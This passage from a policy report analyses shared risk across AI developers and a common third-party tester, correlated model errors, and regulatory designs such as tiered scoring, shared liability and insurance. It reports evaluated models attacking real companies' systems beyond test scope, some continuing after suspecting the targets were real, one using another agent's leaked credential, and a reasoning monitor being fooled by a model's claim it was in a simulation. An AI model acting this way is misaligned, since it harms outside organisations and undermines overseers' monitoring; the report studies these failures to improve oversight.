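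Anthropic found this by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the separate attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during the same kind of exercise (OpenAI, 2026). An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" issue, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's three incidents dated from May and that Irregular confirmed they had the same cause.

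| Developer | Made public | What its models broke into | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations, with a fourth incident found in August | Paused cyber evaluations, added live monitoring and set conditions for outside testers |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access and monitoring with testers |
| Meta | Early August | One company | Began an investigation and promised a full account |
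| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Contacted those affected and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests |

Anthropic made the most detailed changes. Under its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), anyone testing the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should block internet access by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and stop runs that go beyond it. Meta said it had not needed to pause any work but had invested more in safety, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

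The accounts differ on how many evaluation scenarios had the fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single scenario. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and it later found a fourth incident, from January, in another evaluation by the same partner. Open connections in several scenarios would suggest a weakness in how Irregular and its customers set up tests, rather than an isolated mistake. Sabin's source said the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

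Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A fault that rare can still reach every customer, because developers run so many of these tests. If the odds were 1 in 20,000 per run, a developer that made 60,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one incident.

The developers also lost an outside check at about the same time. Irregular paused the affected evaluations. It then cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But Irregular says that some tests need the internet to be realistic, because real attackers use it. Its precaution could therefore cause all its customers to miss the same risks.

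Sharing a tester had one clear benefit. Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to warn its other customers within days. EDF had a similar advantage with its standardised reactors.

### How the models behaved

The developers' models all attacked real systems once they could reach them, but they differed more in what they did next. Google's model stopped each time it realised a target was real, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting this, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). OpenAI's model treated its target as part of the simulation.

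A few runs are not enough to show that one developer's model is safer. In July, Anthropic reported that one of its research models had stopped when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from different points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack. The company also revised its July view that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task.

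The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, had a similar problem the same month. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and it identified 19 events in which they went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them, and another developer's models caused the rest. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left exposed online. Neither company could have discovered this link between the two failures by testing only its own model.

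### Why they used the same tester

In their public accounts of the incidents, the companies do not cite a legal duty as the reason for hiring Irregular. Anthropic says outside partners offer independent assessments and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. OpenAI says independent testing helps it validate and understand risks before release. Irregular also had a strong commercial position. Ynet's *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* describes an $80 million funding round for Irregular and lists the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the company's clients.

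The timing also suggests that the law is not the cause. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini listed Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, as an outside tester. Neither the EU's duties for general-purpose models nor California's law applied yet.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which asks for independent external evaluation, and it assessed Muse Spark 1.1 under its own voluntary framework. Yet it used Irregular too. This is only a rough comparison because the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code.

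The law may still have increased demand for outside testing. Irregular says it typically has to finish an evaluation within 48 to 72 hours. If a stricter rule required more tests before each release and the number of testers stayed the same, each test would get less attention. However, nothing in the accounts shows that time pressure caused the 2026 fault.

### How often models make the same mistakes

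A shared tester is more dangerous if the models it tests have the same weaknesses, because a test that misses a weakness in one model will probably miss it in the others. Several studies have measured how closely models' errors match.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. If N answers have errors of the same typical size and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as useful as averaging

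N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent answers. At 0.59, thirty answers are worth 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families, so buying from several developers would not have helped much.

More capable models can make even more similar errors on a narrow task. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and two of Google's Gemini models to predict how strongly various factors would relate to an outcome in a statistical analysis. Claude's errors correlated at 0.96 with one Gemini model's and 0.97 with the other's, though these figures come from only 34 estimates across four datasets. On the real data, part of the similarity came from the gap between a factor's relationship to the outcome on its own and its relationship once the other factors are held constant. The models may have been making the same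 conceptual mistake.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that deviations within one group of frontier models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks. But a second group of frontier models did far better on some of those tasks.

Yes-or-no questions give another way to check for shared errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 3,000 features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. If the errors were independent and every question were equally hard, each model would need an error rate of 49%, about the same as guessing, to produce that many shared mistakes.

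Forecasts are closer to the judgements a company might ask several models to make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions. By the formula above, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study put the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At the middle of that range, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, though the human range comes from earlier research with different questions.

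Some of this similarity would appear even if the models had nothing in common. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and most models get hard questions wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It counts only cases where two models choose the same wrong answer to a difficult science question, and compares how often this happens with how often other models' wrong answers match.

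Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gives some evidence against shared weaknesses. If groups of models lacked the same knowledge, each model should tend to get the questions that depend on it right or wrong together. Across 24 models, Ali found little sign of this beyond differences in overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters, mainly in one small model. But the method relies on differences between models, so it can't detect a mistake that all 24 make, which is the most worrying kind of shared weakness.

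A larger 2025 study suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

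All of these studies measured wrong answers rather than safety failures. The 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of a shared safety weakness. Text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now several generations old.

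### When one model checks another

Developers and testers increasingly use AI models to grade other models, because people can't read all the output. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. But if Claude tends to overlook the same signs as the models it is checking, a search like this could miss such cases.

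Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this reasoning too. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

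*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If several testers used the same model as a judge, hiring different testers would add less variety than it seemed to.

### What makes the models alike

Developers train on much of the same public text, use many of the same published methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. Some also train on other developers' outputs, as the distillation disputes suggest. Any of these could produce shared mistakes without any regulator's involvement.

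None of these studies separates the effect of regulation from these causes. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so those duties can't explain why its errors resembled its rivals'. At most, regulation could add to the existing similarity. In Zhou's banking model, a common rule did the most harm in a sector that was varied to begin with, and there is less variety for a new rule to reduce if AI models already share many of their mistakes.

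A better test would borrow from the bank stress-test studies. Researchers could give the same questions to models released before and after a rule took effect, with some questions about dangers the rule's tests cover and some about dangers they don't. If the rule caused convergence, the models' errors should become more alike mainly on questions about the covered dangers. Smaller models outside the rule could be a comparison group, although they often learn from larger ones.

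### Audits and the supply of auditors

Demand for outside checks is likely to grow. The White House Accord commits its six signatories to outside audits or evaluations. The EU's code excuses developers from external evaluation if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so its drafters evidently expected a shortage of evaluators. California's law requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any.

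It is unclear how many organisations could do this work for the most capable models. Those already doing some of it include Irregular, AISI, METR and Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tries to make models misbehave before release. Their customers overlap. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, according to thezvi in *AI #192*. If only five organisations were qualified to audit the six signatories, at least two companies would have to share an auditor.

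The EU's code and the Accord both call for testers who are independent of the developer, but neither calls for different developers to use different testers. An auditor that is fully independent of six companies can still make the same mistake at all of them.

Whether variety would be safer depends on whether testers share what they find. Suppose three developers' models have the same dangerous flaw, and each tester has a 20% chance of missing it. If separate testers miss it independently, the results are as follows.

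| | One shared tester | Three separate testers | Three separate testers that warn each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer releases the flaw | 20% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| All three release it | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Without warnings, separate testers make it much less likely that all three developers release the flaw, but more likely that at least one does. In that case, a shared tester would be safer if a single release could cause a catastrophe. With warnings, separate testers make both outcomes much less likely. Real testers would do less well than those in the table, because many use similar methods and AI judges.

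Common tests also let a regulator compare developers' results and see whether risk is rising across the sector, a benefit the table leaves out. If each developer took a different test, a higher score might only mean an easier test. A regulator could get the advantages of both common and varied tests by requiring a common set and also asking each developer to hire a second tester that uses its own methods. That would cost more and might be impractical while qualified testers are scarce.

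Testers would also need a duty to report faults to each other. In 2026, Irregular's customers heard about the open connection privately within days, but other testers had to rely on what the companies made public. Google learned of its incidents in late July but did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google said the incidents had caused no harm. Irregular delayed its account until its customers had commented.

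## Rules designed to tighten as shared risk rises

No law described so far tightens automatically when risk builds up across the sector. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a system that would. It adapts the rules regulators wrote for banks after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and it includes the models developers use inside their own companies. These models are often the most capable, and few laws cover them. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot in the United States, because neither agency that would run the system there can currently compel developers to report.

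Half of the system is for sharing warnings. Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to expert groups that already have response plans. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, such as a technique that defeats safeguards on two developers' models within the same period. In the summer of 2026, such a coordinator could have warned other testers about the open internet connection in Irregular's tests. Without one, they had to rely on what the companies made public.

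The other half sets requirements, which depend on three scores for each model and on how fast the whole sector is advancing.

### Scoring one model

The first score estimates a model's *blast radius*, meaning how much harm it could do if it misbehaved:

blast radius = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the sector so far. Mehta gives the example of an invented Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside one company. It can also write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Model X took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and it scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three numbers gives a blast radius of 3.15 × 10^25.

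The developer has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The regulator would instead use these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it because of the incomplete disclosure.

The second score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It gives more weight to hours from independent testers and from those with fuller access to the model.

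| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 hours short. The developer's own team would need another 1,373 hours to make that up, while a fully independent tester with full access would need only 412. The weights therefore give developers a good reason to give independent testers full access.

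The third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Model X scores 0.62, but its tier requires 0.75, so the developer must cut the model off from most of the network, suspend its access to the pipeline, stop adding users and tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. These rules set safety requirements and limit how quickly a model spreads, but they don't limit the compute used for training.

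Mehta chose all the thresholds and weights for illustration. A real regulator would have to find out which values work.

### Scoring the sector

Developers whose failure would have the widest consequences would face stricter requirements. These would depend on the whole company's footprint, so a company could not escape them by splitting the same work among several lower-scoring models.

The coordinator would then use a *capability surge index* to help decide when to tighten requirements across the sector. The index's main input is the recent growth in the total blast radius of these developers' leading models. Its other inputs are the number of models that have crossed preset danger thresholds and how fast scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising. The coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose how far to change the requirements. The requirements would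 relax when growth slowed.

The index's main input is flawed because it scores each model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous model in the sector. Suppose three developers' models have equal compute and reach, and autonomy scores of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 2.2. If the leading model becomes twice as autonomous, it still scores 1, but the others fall to 0.35 and 0.25. The total drops to 1.6, so the input falls by 27% even though the most advanced model has become more dangerous. If all three models became twice as autonomous, the total would not change. The index's other inputs might reflect the increase, but measuring autonomy against a fixed reference model would avoid the problem.

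The index also measures growth, but much of the danger depends on the level models have already reached. Gan separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of keeping a dangerous one in use, which continues every month. When progress stalls, the risk from training falls, but the risk from existing models remains. Mehta's requirements for each model would still apply then. Relaxing the sector-wide requirements makes sense only if they were meant to slow a surge.

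### The failures Mehta expects

Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail. The most relevant to this report's question is that developers might race to pass a milestone before stricter requirements apply, or might hide their progress. Mehta's main answer is to base the requirements on growth over a recent period and raise them in small, predictable steps, so that no single milestone matters much.

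Basing requirements on past growth gives developers time to use a model before the requirements tighten. Mehta would therefore let the coordinator tighten controls immediately when a test finds a dangerous capability. That removes the delay, but it again ties stricter controls to a milestone, which gives developers a reason not to find the capability. Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company the same incentive, according to GovAI.

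Mehta proposes to counter concealment with audits, penalties for false reports and the rule that counts uncertainty against the developer. If Model X's developer disclosed enough to confirm the central estimates, the model's score would halve and the model would leave the strictest tier. The uncertainty rule therefore rewards a developer for clearing up doubts that the regulator already has. It doesn't address capabilities that the regulator doesn't suspect, so audits would have to find those.

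Developers could also improve their scores without reducing risk. Banks did this with their own risk models, and international rules now stop a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Mehta suggests a similar backstop, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one. This would make gaming harder, but every developer would be scored with the same tables. The robustness score already relies on one standing set of tests. In the American bank stress tests, a common measure coincided with portfolios becoming more alike, so Mehta's backstop could increase convergence.

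The coordinator could become a danger. A government could use the reports to spy on developers' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish companies that fall out of favour, and a hostile government could inherit a system that developers had joined voluntarily. Mehta would limit what the coordinator may collect and use, let developers challenge its decisions in court, and require the legislature to renew the coordinator's powers periodically. Mehta accepts that these measures only reduce the risk.

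The remaining failures are lobbying that captures the regulator, compliance costs that only large companies can afford, countries that offer weaker rules, and useful research that slows down or is done in secret. Mehta would keep requirements light for smaller developers, which lowers their costs but means regulators supervise any risk from them less closely.

The banking analogy also has limits, as Mehta acknowledges. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet because its two sides must match, but nothing comparable exists for a model's capabilities. Markets constantly reprice a bank's risk, but not an AI developer's. AI capabilities can grow sharply within weeks or quarters, while credit booms take years. A central bank can lend to failing banks in a crisis, but nobody can do the equivalent once a misaligned system has spread.

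Capital absorbs losses after a bank has made a mistake, while tests and access controls only make a mistake less likely or less far-reaching. Mehta accepts that ratios and tiers could give false assurance and presents the scores as unfinished tools to test in a pilot.

### Does the rule reward moving with the sector?

Horváth and Wagner found that countercyclical capital requirements reward banks for taking the same risks, because the requirements are relaxed only when the whole sector is short of capital. Mehta's rules tighten when capabilities grow quickly, and it is less clear that a developer would want its ups and downs to match other developers'.

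The answer depends on when the requirement burdens the developer most. Suppose the sector surges half the time, and the requirement is 2 units during a surge and 1 unit otherwise. One developer uses the same methods as its rivals, so it surges and stalls when they do. Another uses different methods and is equally likely to surge or stall whatever the sector does.

| Cost of each unit to the developer | Average cost if it moves with the sector | Average cost on its own path |
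|---|---|---|
| 1 when surging, 3 when stalled | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 when surging, 1 when stalled | 3.5 | 3 |

The first row resembles the banking model. Extra testing might be hardest to pay for when a developer has little new to sell, so a developer on its own path suffers if it stalls while its rivals surge. In the second row, the requirement delays new models, which hurts a developer most when it has a strong model ready. Developers then do better if they surge at different times. With a constant requirement, neither path has an advantage.

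Mehta's system includes both testing and limits on wider use, so the effect could go either way. The banking result probably applies best to developers that depend on outside investors, and less well to those with a rich parent company. A regulator could weaken the incentive by using delays rather than fixed costs, although longer delays give developers more reason to hide a surge or act before the rule tightens.

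Two differences from banking create other problems. There are only a few developers, so each has a large effect on the index, and a leader that has already finished testing could trigger tighter rules that mainly slow its rivals. And if requirements rise for everyone at once, rushed testers could miss flaws in several developers' models in the same months, even if the models had little in common.

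Horváth and Wagner also considered basing each bank's requirement on its own results. That removes the incentive to take the same risks as other banks, but the regulator needs far more information, weaker banks get easier rules, and banks can manipulate the results. Mehta's scores for individual models already work this way. A regulator could keep those scores and drop the sector-wide easing, though it would still have to trust figures that come largely from the developers.

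Leaving the decision to the coordinator brings its own risks. Developers that expect it to give way when they all struggle to comply would have less reason to prepare, which is *joint leniency*. Regulators may also tighten too late. The euro area's central bank found in a review (ECB, 2019) that only a few countries had built up their countercyclical capital requirements, and that they had done so only moderately and recently.

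### Alternatives that target one route

A regulator could instead choose a rule for each route by which developers come to share risks.

| Design | What it mainly addresses | What the regulator needs to know | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge for similarity | Convergence | Whether models and safeguards fail in the same cases | It can favour a worse safeguard because it is unusual |
| Limit on dependence on one model | Many users exposed to one fault | Which models critical services use, including through suppliers | Some users must take a weaker model |
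| Common limit on research compute | Offsetting through speed | How each developer divides its compute | Rivals abroad can keep going |
| Several independent test methods | Convergence on one test | What each method tends to miss | Smaller firms pay for more tests, and results are harder to compare |
| Varied auditors | Shared compliance suppliers | Who tests whom, and whether their methods differ | Few are qualified, and each one needs access to secret models |
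| Gradual thresholds | Racing to beat a rule | A reliable measure of risk at every level | Constant measurement is costly and invites gaming |
| Unannounced thresholds | Stopping just below a known line | Where the danger begins | Firms can't plan, and officials gain arbitrary power |
| Compulsory insurance | Parallel risk-taking | The likely size and frequency of losses with few precedents | One insurer could gain great power over the industry |
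| Shared liability | Parallel risk-taking | Each firm's riskiness and ability to pay | The money may be missing if firms fail together |

Horváth and Wagner preferred charging banks directly for correlation, if regulators could measure it. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 investment managers to study how AI makes investors behave alike. AI developers don't file comparable data, so a regulator would have to run its own secret tests on every leading model. It would have to look for shared safety failures, because similar answers to ordinary questions might not matter.

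Even with perfect measurement, a surcharge could do harm. Suppose two developers can either share a safeguard or use different ones. The shared safeguard fails 6% of the time, always for both at once, while the different safeguards each fail 7% of the time, independently. Using different safeguards cuts the chance of a double failure from 6% to 0.49% but raises the chance of at least one failure from 6% to 13.5%. This reduces expected harm only if a double failure is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a single one. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a surcharge that led the developers to use different safeguards would more than double the risk.

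A limit on dependence restricts how much the companies that use AI models can rely on any one of them. In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that adding more AI agents cannot reduce the risk from a fault in the model they all share. If such a fault has a 1% chance of disabling every agent at once, the chance is still 1% whether there are ten agents or ten thousand. They conclude that regulators must limit dependence on any one model beforehand, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk.

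For irreversible harm, that conclusion depends partly on the assumption that a reviewer cannot stop the harmful action in time. Anthropic's tests of a monitor that blocks actions as they happen suggest that stopping it in time is sometimes possible. Spreading users across several developers would also help less than it seems to if those developers' models share weaknesses.

To discourage developers from sharing testers, a regulator could change Mehta's formula instead of writing a new rule. Suppose the outside contractor in the example also tests two rivals' models, so the regulator counts its hours at half value. Model X's total would fall from 588 to 490, giving its developer more reason to find a different tester. But the few specialists who know all the leading models may be the best testers available, so a large reduction could lower the quality of testing.

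Mehta recommends predictable steps to discourage racing, but also moving thresholds so that developers can't time releases around them. A regulator can partly combine the two by announcing the required standard and varying how it checks compliance, much as European road tests for cars did. Hiding the standard itself would be riskier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups that didn't know where the danger began mostly failed to avoid it.

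### Speed limits and rivals abroad

Mehta's system would let developers train faster as their safety improved, a gap that a common limit on research compute addresses. Gan's model supports such a limit, but the right level is hard to find because it depends on how dangerous racing is. The best share of compute for research is 0.06% if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and 0.72% if it carries a 25% chance. A developer that secretly exceeded the limit would gain on its rivals, so the regulator would need to see inside every large data centre. If the companies agreed on a limit among themselves, they could face a challenge under competition law.

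A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), added a foreign rival that starts six months behind and keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk in the leading country lowered that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the world's overall chance of one. The ceiling slowed the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, which let the rival catch up when both had very capable models.

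This is a serious objection to any rule that tightens as risk rises, because most of the delay such a rule causes comes late. The objection applies less to safety work that doesn't delay development, and it depends on the rival continuing to race.

If both countries pause, each needs time to respond in case the other secretly resumes. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. After 24 months it would need less than six, because computing power keeps growing. The agreement can hold for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, it can't hold at all. The scenario is invented, but it shows why a regulator that plans to slow developers at the most dangerous stage would need checks in other countries before that stage begins.

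### Making developers pay for the risk

An AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer that caused it can pay, so developers have little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other developers cover the excess, with riskier developers paying larger shares. Suppose the damage is $500 billion and the responsible developer can pay $100 billion. Three others, with risk shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, would cover the remaining $400 billion by paying $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion.

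The regulator could estimate riskiness from compute, model size and revenue, much as the American deposit insurer uses formulas to set banks' contributions. Friedman expects developers to watch one another, agree on safety practices and share safety tools. He suggests exempting them from competition law so that they can do this. However, if every developer adopted the same tool, they would all have its flaws.

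One objection is that a company might take more risk if its rivals will help pay. Friedman's cleanest answer is to make the company spend everything it has before they contribute. But Friedman also sees a case for keeping a developer in business if, for example, it is close to a safety breakthrough. Developers that expected such an exception would have less to fear from failure.

Shared liability could discourage recklessness but still reward correlated failure, a separate problem that follows from Acharya's banking model. Suppose developers A and B each have a 10% chance of a disaster that bankrupts them, and the survivor must pay a levy if the other fails. If their failures are independent, B pays 9% of the time. If B copies A so closely that they always fail together, B never pays, because it is bankrupt whenever A is. Helping A cut its risk from 10% to 9% would reduce B's expected payment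 by only a tenth. Collecting the money in advance would remove the incentive to copy, because a developer could not avoid the levy by failing too.

Insurance also collects money in advance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers can reduce harm when they inspect clients, charge more for riskier behaviour or refuse to cover it. But some have underpriced their cover to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, through a specialised insurer that they might own jointly. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

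Such an insurer would have a reason to care whether developers share weaknesses. Suppose it covers three developers, each with a 5% chance of a loss large enough to use up the insurer's reserves. The chance of two or more losses is 0.7% if the failures are independent, but 5% if they always happen together. The insurer should therefore charge more for shared weaknesses, unless it expects the government to rescue it. But the developers would all follow the insurer's safety code, so a mistake in that code could affect them all. And if cover is too expensive for smaller developers, the industry could become more concentrated.

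### A fixed strict rule, or no tightening

A regulator could avoid many of these problems with a strict rule that doesn't change with conditions in the sector. In Horváth and Wagner's model, a constant requirement gives banks no reason to correlate their risks, and in Zhou's, a tight enough limit makes joint failures rarer. Nobody has to spot a surge in time or decide when to relax the rule, and developers can plan years ahead.

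It is hard to set requirements at a level that stays right. Friedman gives the example of a rule that applies only to models above a certain size, which would miss smaller ones that become dangerous as designs improve. If the regulator instead sets requirements strict enough for the models it expects in several years, developers pay for protection that today's models may not need, which would be hardest for small companies.

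The regulator could fix the formula for required testing instead of the level. If a model with a blast radius of 5 × 10^25 needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing, one with twice the blast radius would need 2,000. Requirements would rise with each developer's own risk and never ease just because the rest of the sector had slowed. The formula would still not account for flaws that several developers share, so the regulator would need to check for those separately.

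Opponents of any tightening can point out that nobody has shown that such scores predict disasters, and that a false sense of safety could be worse than acknowledged uncertainty. A coordinator's new powers can outlast the government that created them. Strict rules may also delay useful products, favour the largest companies and shift development to less careful countries. If fear of disaster is already holding developers back, better safeguards could even lead them to race each other.

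Those drawbacks have to be weighed against leaving the rules unchanged. In Gan's model, a stricter safety requirement makes catastrophe less likely even though developers speed up. The case against tightening is most persuasive for a speed limit that binds only one country. It is much weaker for a duty on testers to warn each other about faults, which would take little effort, slow nobody down and require no score for the sector.
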